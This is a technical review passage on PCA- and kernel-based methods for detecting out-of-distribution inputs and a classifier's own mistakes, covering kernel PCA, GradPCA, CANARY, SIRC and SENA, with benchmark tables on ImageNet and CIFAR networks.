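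Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, addressed the length problem directly. They divided the residual length by the length of the activation vector before centring, $\lVert r\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$. According to Fang and colleagues, they found even this version too weak to use alone, so they multiplied it into an existing confidence score. With the energy score, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, the combination is

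$$S = \left(1-\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}\right)\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}.$$

A high $S$ indicates a familiar input. The energy score is high when at least one logit is high, and the factor multiplying it reduces it more when more of the activation vector lies outside the subspace. Guan and colleagues tested the method on several benchmarks, including one made from 100 randomly chosen ImageNet categories, and reported that combining this factor with the energy score gave the best results to date.

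Fang and colleagues applied the same formula to ResNet-50 with the full ImageNet. It raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.820 to 0.846 and that of the energy score from 0.862 to 0.888. It also raised that of ReAct, a method that cuts off unusually large penultimate activations before computing the logits, from 0.930 to 0.958. The residual therefore contains some information that these scores lack. But the gain was similar each time, and the choice of score to combine with the residual affected the AUROC far more than adding the residual did.

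### Kernel PCA

Kernel PCA applies a nonlinear function to the activation vectors and then runs ordinary PCA on the results. This can detect a point at the empty centre of a circle of activations, which ordinary PCA misses because the centre lies in the principal subspace. If the circle has radius 1 and is centred on the origin, we can give every point $(x, y)$ a third coordinate, $x^2+y^2$, which is 1 on the circle and 0 at the centre. PCA on the mapped circle keeps the two horizontal directions, so the centre now has a residual of 1.

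For activation vectors, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a function $\Phi$ that turns an activation vector into a new list of numbers.
2. Apply $\Phi$ to the activation vector of every training example.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of the mapped vectors, and keep the leading principal components.
4. For a new input, compute $\Phi(h)$, subtract the mapped mean and measure the length of the residual. This length is the kernel reconstruction error.

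Kernel PCA is named after the kernel, a function $k(h_1,h_2)$ that returns the inner product of $\Phi(h_1)$ and $\Phi(h_2)$ and so measures how similar two vectors are after the mapping. Classical kernel PCA uses a table of kernel values for every pair of training examples, which would have about 1.6 trillion entries for ImageNet's 1,281,167 training photographs. Fang and colleagues avoid this table by computing $\Phi$ explicitly.

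Their simplest choice is the cosine kernel, for which $\Phi(h)=h/\lVert h\rVert$. This rescales every activation vector to length 1, leaving only its direction. Guan and colleagues corrected for length after fitting the subspace. Correcting for it before the fit, as the cosine kernel does, also stops long training vectors from dominating the principal components.

The Gaussian kernel, $k(h_1,h_2)=e^{-\gamma\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert^2}$, is close to 1 for neighbouring vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. Fang and colleagues apply it to the rescaled vectors. They took the idea from a nearest-neighbour detector that flags inputs far from every training vector and works much better when it rescales the vectors first. They inferred from this that distances between rescaled vectors separate inputs inside the training distribution from those outside it, so the mapping should preserve those distances.

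The exact $\Phi$ for a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many coordinates. In 2024, Fang and colleagues approximated it with 4,096 randomly chosen cosine waves, each of which turns a vector into one number. In 2025, they instead picked 2,048 training examples as landmarks and described each vector by its similarity to them, a technique called the Nyström method.

The table below gives their results for ResNet-50. The last column is the share of images from outside the training distribution that are accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of images from inside it.

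| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average AUROC | Foreign images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.877 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.796 | 0.820 | 67% |
| ViM | 0.871 | 0.817 | 0.778 | 0.967 | 0.858 | 62% |
| Plain PCA residual | 0.520 | 0.449 | 0.452 | 0.878 | 0.575 | 84% |
| Gaussian kernel alone (random waves) | 0.508 | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.506 | 95% |
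| Cosine kernel | 0.834 | 0.799 | 0.738 | 0.983 | 0.839 | 58% |
| Cosine, then Gaussian (random waves) | 0.893 | 0.837 | 0.789 | 0.981 | 0.875 | 49% |
| Cosine, then Gaussian (landmarks) | 0.912 | 0.902 | 0.853 | 0.974 | 0.910 | 38% |

Fang and colleagues argue that plain PCA fails because a linear subspace cannot separate familiar activations from foreign ones. But rescaling the vectors to length 1 accounts for nearly four fifths of the improvement from 0.575 to 0.910, and the more elaborate Gaussian mapping accounts for the rest. A curved surface also does not help by itself. The Gaussian kernel without rescaling did no better than guessing, and two other kernels, Laplacian and polynomial, made the cosine version worse when the researchers approximated them with random features.

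The width of the Gaussian kernel, set by $\gamma$, also needs tuning. If $\gamma$ is very large, the mapped vectors are nearly at right angles to one another and PCA has no structure to find. If it is very small, the method approaches plain PCA. In 2024, Fang and colleagues listed their hand-picked kernels and carefully tuned settings as a limitation.

The choice of landmarks mattered almost as much as the choice of kernel. Landmarks drawn at random gave an AUROC of 0.872, about the same as random waves. The 0.910 came from using the training photographs with the lowest energy scores, where the network was least confident, as landmarks. Using the most confident ones gave 0.838. Fang and colleagues explain that low-energy photographs lie near the edge of the familiar region, where randomly drawn landmarks leave gaps. Discarding misclassified examples would probably remove some of these photographs,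 so it isn't obvious that choosing landmarks this way would work for a model fitted only to correctly classified examples.

The kernel method doesn't always detect outside inputs better than ordinary PCA, which fits a flat surface. When Ndiour and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel on their CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers rose from 0.485 to 0.924 at the second measured layer from the output and from 0.772 to 0.985 at the third, but fell from 0.967 to 0.939 at the layer nearest the output. They suggest that the activations are more regular near the output and have a more complicated shape further from it. The pattern was different in ResNet-50, where the kernel method gave its best result, 0.910, at the last block and only 0.805 at the block before it.

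On a ViT-B/16 pretrained on a larger image collection before ImageNet, the landmark version had an average AUROC of 0.889, better than the maximum softmax probability (0.871) but worse than ViM (0.899) or the Mahalanobis distance (0.907). Fang and colleagues also combined their two kernel versions. The combination accepted 32% of images from outside the training distribution, the lowest share of any method they tried, and they describe it as a new state of the art on that basis. However, its AUROC was 0.886, lower than that of several other methods, and it did poorly on textures.

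With ReAct added on ResNet-50, the landmark version reached 0.968, against 0.958 for the flat residual of Guan and colleagues with the same addition. So most of the kernel's large lead over plain PCA disappears once the flat version is corrected for length and combined with ReAct. The kernel score is still more practical than nearest-neighbour search. It takes about 0.2 milliseconds and 83 megabytes of memory per input, whereas the nearest-neighbour detector takes 16 milliseconds and stores 20 gigabytes of training vectors.

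### PCA on gradients

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) fits a flat surface to gradients instead of activation vectors. A gradient has one number per weight, which is how much the network's output would change if that weight changed slightly. By default, GradPCA uses only the weights of the last hidden layer and combines the logits into a single output.

In well-trained classifiers, inputs from the same class tend to have similar gradients, and inputs from different classes have nearly unrelated ones. The gradients of familiar inputs therefore lie close to a subspace with about one dimension per class. To find it, Seleznova and colleagues average the gradients within each class and run PCA on the averages, which for CIFAR-100 means 100 vectors instead of 50,000. They then centre the gradient of a new input and divide the length of its projection onto the subspace by its full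 length. If $g$ is the centred gradient and $r$ its residual, the score is

$$s = \sqrt{1-\frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means the gradient lies entirely in the subspace. Like the score of Guan and colleagues, this score depends on the size of the residual relative to the whole vector, so the vector's length does not affect it.

Seleznova and colleagues also prove when a detector of this type can work, for any feature vector $h(x)$ computed from an input $x$. Let $S$ be the average of $h(x)h(x)^{\top}$ over familiar inputs. If $h$ is continuous at a new input $x$ and $h(x)$ lies partly outside the subspace that $S$ spans, then $x$ lies outside the region that the familiar data occupy. The converse can fail, because many inputs from outside that region may also have feature vectors in the subspace.

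The detector can detect unfamiliar inputs only if the feature vectors of familiar inputs span fewer dimensions than those of all possible inputs. Otherwise the projection returns every vector unchanged and the residual is always zero, as it is when the user keeps every PCA component. Logits don't meet this condition, because a network trained to separate $C$ classes spreads its familiar inputs over all $C$ dimensions. Whether penultimate activations meet it depends on the network and the number of classes.

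Real data only approximately occupy a subspace, and the guarantee weakens as the approximation gets worse. Suppose that an ideal $S$ has $C$ nonzero eigenvalues, the smallest of them $\lambda_C$, and that the measured matrix differs from it by at most $\epsilon$. An input is then certain to be foreign if $s^2$, computed here without centring, is below

$$1-\frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_C-\epsilon}.$$

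With $\lambda_C=1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, this threshold is 0.89. With $\epsilon=0.3$ it falls to 0.14, and at one third the guarantee disappears.

In the experiments, GradPCA performed more consistently than the other methods, though it was not always the best. On a CIFAR-100 network pretrained on a larger dataset, its average AUROC was 0.940, the highest of any method. On a CIFAR-100 network without pretraining, it averaged 0.860, behind another method, GAIA, at 0.886. On ImageNet, it scored 0.902 without pretraining and 0.821 with pretraining, where the maximum softmax probability scored 0.617. The comparison doesn't include PCA on activations, so it doesn't show whether gradients are a better input for PCA or whether GradPCA benefits mainly from using relative length.

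Seleznova and colleagues conclude that methods which model the region of normal features work best on pretrained networks, while methods based on signs of uncertainty do relatively well without pretraining. The Mahalanobis distance fits this pattern on CIFAR-100, where it scored 0.907 on the pretrained network and 0.837 on the one without pretraining. The maximum softmax probability scored 0.821 on both. But the two networks also had different architectures, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap between the Mahalanobis scores.

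### A comparison across architectures

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared about twenty detection scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network they trained from scratch, and on a pretrained vision transformer they fine-tuned. The in-distribution images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with its fine or coarse labels, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

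They sorted the datasets from outside the training distribution into near, middle and far using CLIP, a separate model that relates images to text. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 was near, house numbers were in the middle, and textures were far. They replaced AUROC with the rate of wrong answers a user would accept at different thresholds for trusting the network, calculated as a share of either the accepted answers or all inputs. Any answer to an image from outside the training distribution counted as wrong.

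Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the scores from best to worst within each combination of dataset, training method and measure, because raw values from different datasets are not comparable. They used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would allow. They then compared the scores in pairs using Conover's test, with Holm's correction for the large number of comparisons. This gave a leading group of scores with no statistically significant differences between them.

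On the vision transformer, the kernel PCA error and GradNorm, a score based on the size of the gradient, were competitive at all three distances. The kernel error did better when there were fewer classes. Other scores led on VGG-13. Scores based on the size of the logits did well against near collections, while the best scores against more distant ones used the nearest training examples, the distance to the boundary between classes or the angle to a typical vector of the predicted class.

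Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to how tightly each network's activations cluster by class. In VGG-13 trained on Tiny ImageNet, each class's activation vectors lie close to their average, and the averages nearly align with the output weights, so comparing a new vector with the class averages works well. The transformer's classes are looser and keep more of the structure from pretraining, so a fitted surface describes them better than a single average per class. This explanation is plausible, but the study covers only two architectures, one pretrained and one not, so its results can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining.

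They also used PCA as a filter for other detectors. They projected each activation vector onto the principal subspace and computed the other scores from the projection, which discards the part that a residual detector measures. On VGG-13, using a single subspace for all classes improved some of the nearest-neighbour and class-average scores. On the transformer, projecting onto the predicted class's subspace helped more, especially for GradNorm. The residual that one detector uses to recognise unfamiliar inputs can therefore act as noise in another detector's score.

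Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned settings such as the kernel width on validation data to optimise one of their measures, so the methods might rank differently on another. The pretraining images may also have included categories that the study treats as outside the training distribution. The rankings may not hold for other kinds of images, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a medical benchmark in which methods that succeed on natural photographs often failed.

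### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Benchmark designers usually try to pick test collections whose categories do not overlap with the training classes. Seleznova and colleagues, for example, used curated subsets of Places, SUN and iNaturalist because the full collections share many categories with ImageNet. Any label the network gives to an image from outside the training classes is wrong. The tests therefore contain no case like the photographed house number 7 that a digit classifier reads correctly, and they cannot measure how often a detector would reject correct answers on unfamiliar inputs.

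These benchmarks can also penalise a detector for catching the network's mistakes. If a benchmark treats every familiar photograph as normal, flagging a misclassified one counts as a false alarm. Suppose a network classifies 84.5% of familiar photographs correctly, as ViT-B/16 does, and a score rates all its right answers as trustworthy and all its mistakes and all foreign images as equally suspicious. That score would be ideal for avoiding wrong answers, but its AUROC in the benchmark would be only 0.92. Another score could reach 1.0 by rating every foreign image as more suspicious than every familiar one, even if it ranked the network's mistakes at random among the familiar photographs.

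Seleznova and colleagues suggest that an input is effectively familiar only if the model can classify it correctly, which would make detecting unfamiliar inputs the same problem as detecting misclassified ones. But their guarantee is about the region that the familiar data occupy, and a hastily written 7 from the MNIST test set belongs to that region even if the network misclassifies it as a 1.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier removed misclassified familiar images from their tests on foreign inputs and tested separately whether each score ranks correct classifications above incorrect ones. In that separate test, the leading groups on both networks consisted mostly of scores computed from the softmax probabilities, including the maximum softmax probability itself. These simple scores consistently outperformed the specialised detectors of foreign inputs.

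## Experiments on catching a classifier's own mistakes

The softmax score ranks a network's answers well, so a distance from normal activations may be more useful as an addition to it than as a replacement. Shin and Kim built CANARY on this idea. It measures how unusual a new photograph's residual is for the predicted class and combines the result with the maximum softmax probability.

### How CANARY scores an answer

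CANARY leaves the network's weights unchanged.

1. Run the training photographs through the network and discard the misclassified ones. Fit PCA to the penultimate activation vectors of the rest and keep 512 components.
2. Compute the residual of each remaining photograph and store the residuals by class.
3. For a new photograph, compute the residual and look up the stored residuals of the predicted class. Record the distance $d$ to the 100th nearest of them.
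4. Turn $d$ into a percentile $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation photographs with a larger distance. Turn the maximum softmax probability into a percentile $s_m$ in the same way, so that a high value of either one indicates a trustworthy answer.
5. Combine the two percentiles into one score, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$S = w\ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r.$$

The third step differs from the methods in the previous sections because CANARY doesn't use the length of the residual. A photograph can lie far from the principal subspace and still get a good score, as long as at least 100 correctly classified photographs of the predicted class have similar residuals.

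The surface is also hardly low-dimensional, since on ViT-B/16 its 512 components span two thirds of the 768 dimensions. More accurately, CANARY drops the 512 directions in which activations vary most and compares photographs in the remaining 256.

Suppose two photographs have softmax percentiles of 0.60 and 0.62. The first has a median residual distance, so its $s_r$ is 0.50. The second has a larger distance than 98% of correct validation photographs, so its $s_r$ is 0.02. With $w = 0.95$, their scores are −0.52 and −0.65, so the second photograph now ranks below the first. If its softmax percentile had been 0.80, it would have scored −0.41 and still ranked above the first. At this weight, the residual mostly reorders photographs that have similar softmax scores.

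To choose $w$, Shin and Kim split the clean validation photographs in half, maximised AUROC on one half and checked the result on the other. They repeated this with five random splits and averaged the results. The chosen $w$ ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, depending on the network. CANARY therefore needs labelled examples of the network's mistakes to set $w$, even though it fits the surface without them.

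### The argument for a second number

Shin and Kim argue that the maximum softmax probability misses almost all small changes in the activation vector. If the vector moves by a small amount $\delta$, the top probability $p$ changes by about $g^{\top}\delta$, where

$$g = p\Big(w_{\hat y} - \sum_c p_c w_c\Big).$$

Here $w_c$ is the vector of output weights for class $c$, $p_c$ is that class's probability, and $\hat y$ is the predicted class. A small move at right angles to $g$ leaves $p$ unchanged to first order, and a 768-dimensional space has 767 independent directions like this. The 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier can preserve everything in the activation vector, so the information is lost when the logits are reduced to a single number.

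The formula also implies that the problem is worst for confident answers. The expression in brackets equals $\sum_{c\neq\hat y} p_c(w_{\hat y}-w_c)$, which shrinks towards zero as the other classes' probabilities do. At a top probability of 0.999, small moves in any direction hardly affect the score.

However, this argument holds only for small moves. The direction of $g$ changes from point to point, so a larger move can change $p$ even if it starts at right angles to $g$. Any smooth score that reduces the vector to one number has the same limitation, including the length of the residual and CANARY's combined score. Shin and Kim therefore treat the argument as a necessary condition, that a useful second score has to vary in directions the softmax score misses. Which of those directions matter has to be determined by experiment.

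The researchers built versions of the detector that differed in how they separated the residual, how they measured distance, and whether they compared a photograph with its predicted class or with all classes. When the detector was used alone on ViT-B/16, comparing with the predicted class instead of all classes raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points, while the other two choices changed it by 2.1 and 1.5 points. When the detector was combined with the softmax score, this advantage fell to about 0.2 points across the networks.

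A distance that measures how well an input fits its predicted class can rank answers well on its own and still add little to the softmax score. Shin and Kim call this *conditional redundancy*. It happens because training pushes the classes apart in the directions that the output layer uses, so the softmax score already reflects that fit. Shin and Kim conclude that only the residual, which leaves out the directions that separate the classes, adds something new.

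The choice of reference group still affected the results on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. A residual score that used all classes made the combined score on ViT-B/16 worse than the softmax score alone. The version that used the predicted class gave a gain on every network.

### Results on shifted photographs

The main experiment tested five networks trained for ImageNet under 77 conditions each, for a total of 385. Of the 77 conditions, 75 came from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The other two were ImageNet-R, a collection of renditions of familiar objects, and ImageNet-A.

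The photographs in these tests come from altered or unfamiliar sources, but they show classes that the network was trained on. Each photograph therefore has a correct label, and a detector is penalized for flagging a photograph that the network classifies correctly.

The main error measure assumes that a user accepts only the answers with the highest trust scores. *Coverage* is the share of answers accepted, and *risk* is the error rate among them. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage. An accurate network has a small AURC even if its scores rank its answers badly, so Shin and Kim subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers. The difference, called the *excess AURC* (e-AURC), is zero for a perfect ranking.

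If five answers, ranked from most to least confident, are right, wrong, right, right and wrong, the risk as the user accepts one more at a time is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, an average of 0.297. If both wrong answers came last, the average would be 0.130. The e-AURC is the difference, 0.167, which would appear as 167 in the table below because its values are multiplied by 1,000.

| Network | Softmax AUROC, clean photographs | Weight on softmax | Softmax AUROC, shifted | CANARY AUROC, shifted | Softmax e-AURC | CANARY e-AURC |
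|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 87.5 | 78.0 |

CANARY matched or improved on the softmax score in 382 of the 385 conditions by e-AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002, which Shin and Kim attribute to the random splits they used for tuning. The 385 conditions are not independent tests, because 375 of them use corrupted copies of the same validation photographs, run through five networks.

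The gains over the softmax score are small. Out of every 10,000 pairs of one correctly classified and one misclassified photograph, CANARY puts about eight more in the correct order on ViT-B/16. On EfficientNet-B4, it puts about 88 more in the correct order, compared with about 1,680 that the softmax score gets wrong. Averaged over thresholds, the share of all photographs that EfficientNet-B4 misclassifies but that are still accepted falls from 15.5% to 15.3%.

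The largest gains were on natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, EfficientNet-B4's AUROC rose from 0.8133 to 0.8413. On ObjectNet, another collection of real photographs, which Shin and Kim kept for a separate test, EfficientNet-B4's AUROC rose from 0.8023 to 0.8197, but ViT-B/16's stayed at 0.8217. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's AUROC rose from 0.5538 to 0.5562, still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

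CANARY helped most where the softmax score was weakest on clean photographs. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law, which would let a user estimate the benefit before deployment. They checked it on two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same architecture and pretraining but different fine-tuning. The version with a clean softmax AUROC of 0.8783 gained 0.08 percentage points under shift, and the one with 0.8651 gained 0.42. The architecture can't explain this difference, but fine-tuning also changes the hidden activations, so the weaker softmax score may not be the only cause. Shin and Kim describe the law as an empirical pattern.

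### Rivals that use activations

Many detectors that work well on foreign images do badly in these tests. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.42 over the shifted photographs, although it had scored 0.91 for detecting foreign images on a network with the same architecture. ViM scored 0.71.

The closest rival to CANARY is SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis (2022) introduced in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* to reject both mistakes and foreign inputs with one score. SIRC combines the softmax confidence, as evidence of mistakes, with a second quantity that helps to identify foreign inputs. Shin and Kim tested two versions of SIRC, one using the length of the activation residual as the second quantity and the other using the total size of the activation vector.

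SIRC with the residual length did slightly better than CANARY on ResNet-50 (an AUROC of 0.8407 against 0.8401), which Shin and Kim regard as a tie. It did worse on the other four networks, and on ViT-B/16 its AUROC of 0.8471 was below that of the plain softmax score. In its worst condition it lost 0.039. The comparison tests only half of what SIRC is designed for, since none of the photographs came from unknown classes.

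The residual length beat the total size on all five main networks. The order was reversed on DINOv2, which learned its features without class labels. There, SIRC with the total size averaged 0.8550, ahead of CANARY at 0.8538. The evidence for using the residual as the second quantity therefore depends partly on how the network learned its features.

Results for fDBD, a detector that uses the distance to the boundaries between classes, conflict with the conclusion about redundancy. On ImageNet-R, fDBD had a higher AUROC than CANARY with all five networks. With ViT-B/16, for example, fDBD had 0.8559, CANARY 0.8289 and the softmax score 0.8272. fDBD beat the softmax score by too much to be redundant with it on those photographs. Shin and Kim attribute whatever fDBD adds to an off-manifold component in its score, but that explanation needs to be tested on ImageNet-R.

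fDBD is much less dependable. It matched the softmax score's AUROC in only 40 of the 385 conditions and fell up to 0.066 below it in the rest. CANARY misses some of the best possible results but almost never does worse than the score it starts from. Its high weight on the softmax score makes this trade-off likely.

### What the PCA step contributes

An experiment in the appendices to Shin and Kim's paper bears directly on whether the fitted surface matters. They varied the number of components from zero to 90% of the vector's length and measured the combined score under shift. With zero components, CANARY removes nothing and compares whole activation vectors. The score's AUROC never changed by more than 0.0021 on any network.

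On Swin-B, the change was less than 0.001 between zero and 512 components, while CANARY's total gain on that network is 0.0079, so at least 87% of the gain remains without any PCA. Shin and Kim explain that the directions PCA would have removed carry information already in the softmax score, so keeping them does no harm. But this also means that removing them isn't necessary, despite Shin and Kim's claim that a detector avoids redundancy only by projecting the principal subspace away. The gain appears to come mainly from using the distance to correct examples of the predicted class. PCA's clearest benefit is that it shortens the stored vectors, from 768 numbers to 256 on ViT-B/16.

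Using PCA rather than another method to form the residual also makes little difference. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, and the part it fails to rebuild can serve as a residual. With the nearest-neighbour distance, residuals from PCA, an ordinary autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to the compressed version, gave AUROCs within 0.2 percentage points of one another.

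A sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each vector from 32 entries in a learned dictionary of 6,144, detected mistakes less well than PCA. Its residuals gave an AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.766 for PCA, even though it left slightly less variance unexplained than PCA with 256 components (26.2% against 27.8%). Because the autoencoder uses different entries for each photograph, two photographs of the same class can have residuals that point in unrelated directions.

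Kernel PCA did no better at catching the classifier's mistakes. Its reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.75, and combining it with the softmax score gave worse results in six of eight tests. Multiplying a confidence score by a factor based on the reconstruction error improved the detection of foreign images, but here it lowered the softmax AUROC by 5.6 to 10.6 percentage points. Replacing CANARY's ordinary PCA with PCA on vectors rescaled to length 1 changed its AUROC by at most 0.0007.

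### Heavy tails and uneven classes

Shin and Kim chose the nearest-neighbour distance because it requires no assumption about the shape of the residuals' distribution, which varies between networks. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and positive when extreme values are more common. For the typical class, it was 0.12 on ViT-B/16 and 0.24 on DINOv2, but between 1.0 and 2.1 on the other four networks.

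They then compared the nearest-neighbour distance with normal distributions fitted to the residuals. On ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, a separate covariance matrix for each class worked about as well as nearest neighbours (0.748 against 0.747 on ViT-B/16). On the networks with heavy tails, it did worse than both nearest neighbours and a single covariance matrix for all classes. On Swin-B, for example, it scored 0.740, compared with 0.760 for nearest neighbours and 0.754 for the single matrix.

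Shin and Kim blame the heavy tails, but the number of dimensions could also be the cause. ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 have residuals with 256 dimensions, while the others have between 512 and 1,536. ImageNet has about 1,280 training photographs per class, which is enough to estimate a covariance matrix in 256 dimensions but not in 1,536. The networks with heavy tails are the same ones with too little data per class, so we can't separate the two causes from this experiment.

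On every network, classes whose residuals spread more widely tended to have more errors, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.64. CANARY converts distances to percentiles using photographs from all classes together, so predictions of a widely spread class tend to get lower trust scores. Some of the detector's success may come from recognising difficult classes rather than unusual photographs within a class.

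### The effect of fitting only to correct examples

Shin and Kim do not report how CANARY performs when it is fitted to all training examples instead of only the correctly classified ones. Their ablations change the basis, the distance, the reference group and the number of components, but always exclude misclassified examples from the fit. The experiments therefore can't show that excluding them improves detection.

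CANARY's design suggests that filtering out misclassified photographs would have little effect. Suppose 5% of a class's training photographs were errors, scattered evenly among the correct ones. If CANARY kept them, the 100th nearest example would be roughly the 95th nearest correct one, which is almost as far away as the 100th nearest correct one. Adding errors to the validation set used for the percentiles would change only how the two scores combine, not how each one ranks the photographs. Removing the PCA step hardly affects the result, so a slightly different PCA fit should not matter much either. The filter could matter more if the errors formed a tight cluster that new errors also fell into.

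### Where the residual fails

On networks trained for CIFAR-100, the residual score alone reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 to 0.57, compared with about 0.75 on ViT-B/16. CANARY gave the softmax score a weight of 0.90 to 0.95, and adding the residual score helped little. Under corruption, the combination raised the AUROC from 0.7915 to 0.7959 on one network and from 0.7871 to 0.7882 on the other. On the second network, CANARY did slightly worse than the softmax score alone in 14 of 75 conditions. fDBD did better on both networks, with an AUROC of about 0.80.

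Shin and Kim note that both are convolutional networks. That can't be the whole reason, because ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4 are convolutional too, and their residual scores reached 0.72 and 0.76 on ImageNet. The amount of data may also matter. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so the 100th nearest neighbour lies about a fifth of the way through the class, compared with about a twelfth for ImageNet. This makes the measure of what is typical nearby coarser.

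CANARY also can't detect a confident error whose activation vector looks typical of the wrong class. For these cases, Shin and Kim suggest adding information other than the residual, such as the distance to the class boundary or checks on the image itself. Their gains on ImageNet-A show that the residual does help detect some difficult photographs, but Shin and Kim do not estimate how many confident errors it misses.

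### Using wrong answers as examples

A detector can also learn from the network's errors, at the price of needing enough of them. Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, in *SENA* (2023), describe a monitor that stores activations from both correct and incorrect classifications. It uses no PCA. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Collect the penultimate activation vectors of training images with that label, and separate those that the network classified correctly from those it did not.
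2. Estimate how densely the correct vectors are packed around each one, and keep the densest 10% as representatives.
3. Measure the distances among the representatives, and between the representatives and the incorrect vectors.
4. Find the range where the two sets of distances overlap. Set the threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation of the distances in that range.
5. For a new image that the network assigns to this class, raise an alarm if its average distance to the representatives exceeds the threshold.

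The distances overlapped in CIFAR-10, where some incorrect vectors were closer to correct ones than correct ones were to each other. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that a monitor cannot assume that errors lie outside the region of correct activations, a difficulty CANARY also has with errors typical of the wrong class. They keep only the densest examples partly to sharpen the contrast.

The incorrect examples in SENA may not be the most useful ones. The threshold of the cat monitor is set using pictures of cats that the network labelled as something else. But the monitor runs when the network labels a picture as a cat, so the errors it has to detect are pictures of other things labelled as cats.

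Ferreira and colleagues tested whether SENA flagged wrong answers, whatever their source, and counted the rejection of a right answer as a false alarm. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when alarms and errors coincide exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. In 16 experiments with new kinds of object, SENA and an earlier activation monitor, Outside-the-Box, tied for the best average rank, and the maximum softmax probability came last. In one of these, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the new data, SENA had an MCC of 0.60, compared with 0.33 for the maximum softmax probability.

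SENA was less consistent in 16 experiments with altered images of familiar objects. Its MCC was higher than the softmax score's on CIFAR-10 images with shuffled pixels (0.56 against 0.33), but lower on house numbers with increased contrast (0.28 against 0.46). Both activation monitors rejected many correct answers in these tests.

The softmax score's low MCC is consistent with its high AUROC in other experiments. A score can rank answers well, which AUROC measures, and still perform badly at a threshold chosen from unrepresentative examples. MCC depends on a single threshold, and Ferreira and colleagues set the one for softmax on training data, where a network makes few mistakes. Testing with a preset threshold is closer to real use, but the result depends on both the score and the choice of threshold.

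Gorbett and Blanchard made more use of errors by training their linear classifier on equal numbers of correct and faulty examples. This extra supervision helped little with ordinary misclassified images. The classifier's AUROC was 0.939 on CIFAR-10, against 0.930 for the maximum softmax probability, and 0.847 against 0.860 on Tiny ImageNet. On ImageNet it was either 0.868 or 0.898, against 0.853. The correct figure is unclear because the column labels in the results conflict with the abstract.

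The difference was much larger among CIFAR-10 examples with a maximum probability above 0.99999. On these, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.513 and the linear classifier 0.922. Part of this gap arises because the selection leaves almost no variation in the softmax score. The faulty examples also included foreign, corrupted and adversarial images, so the result doesn't show how well activations reveal confident mistakes on ordinary photographs.

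When Gorbett and Blanchard trained the classifier without any misclassified images, its AUROC for detecting them fell to 0.863, below the softmax score's 0.930, even though its inputs included the softmax probabilities. Its training on other faults carried over only partly to ordinary mistakes.

### Subspaces in networks trained on wrong labels

A filter that keeps only correctly classified training examples also keeps mislabelled ones if the network has memorised their labels. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, trained networks until most of them fitted the altered labels almost perfectly, and tested them on images with true labels.

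They then fitted a separate principal subspace to the activations of each class, as defined by the altered labels, and kept 99% of the variance. To force each subspace through the origin, they added the negative of every activation vector before running PCA. A new vector goes to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle $\theta$ with it. If $r$ is the part of the vector $h$ outside that subspace, then

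$$\sin\theta = \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

so the method picks the class with the smallest residual relative to the length of the vector. It uses the residual to choose an answer, whereas CANARY uses it to judge the answer that the network has already given.

These subspaces were often more accurate than the network. In one test, Ketha and Ramaswamy randomly redrew the labels of 80% of the MNIST training digits, which left about 72% of the labels wrong because some draws reproduced the original. The network classified 34% of the test digits correctly, while the subspaces from its later layers classified over 80% correctly. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, the figures were about 25% and 75%. Among the partly altered training sets, the best layer did worse than the network in only one case, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels redrawn, and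 the difference was slight.

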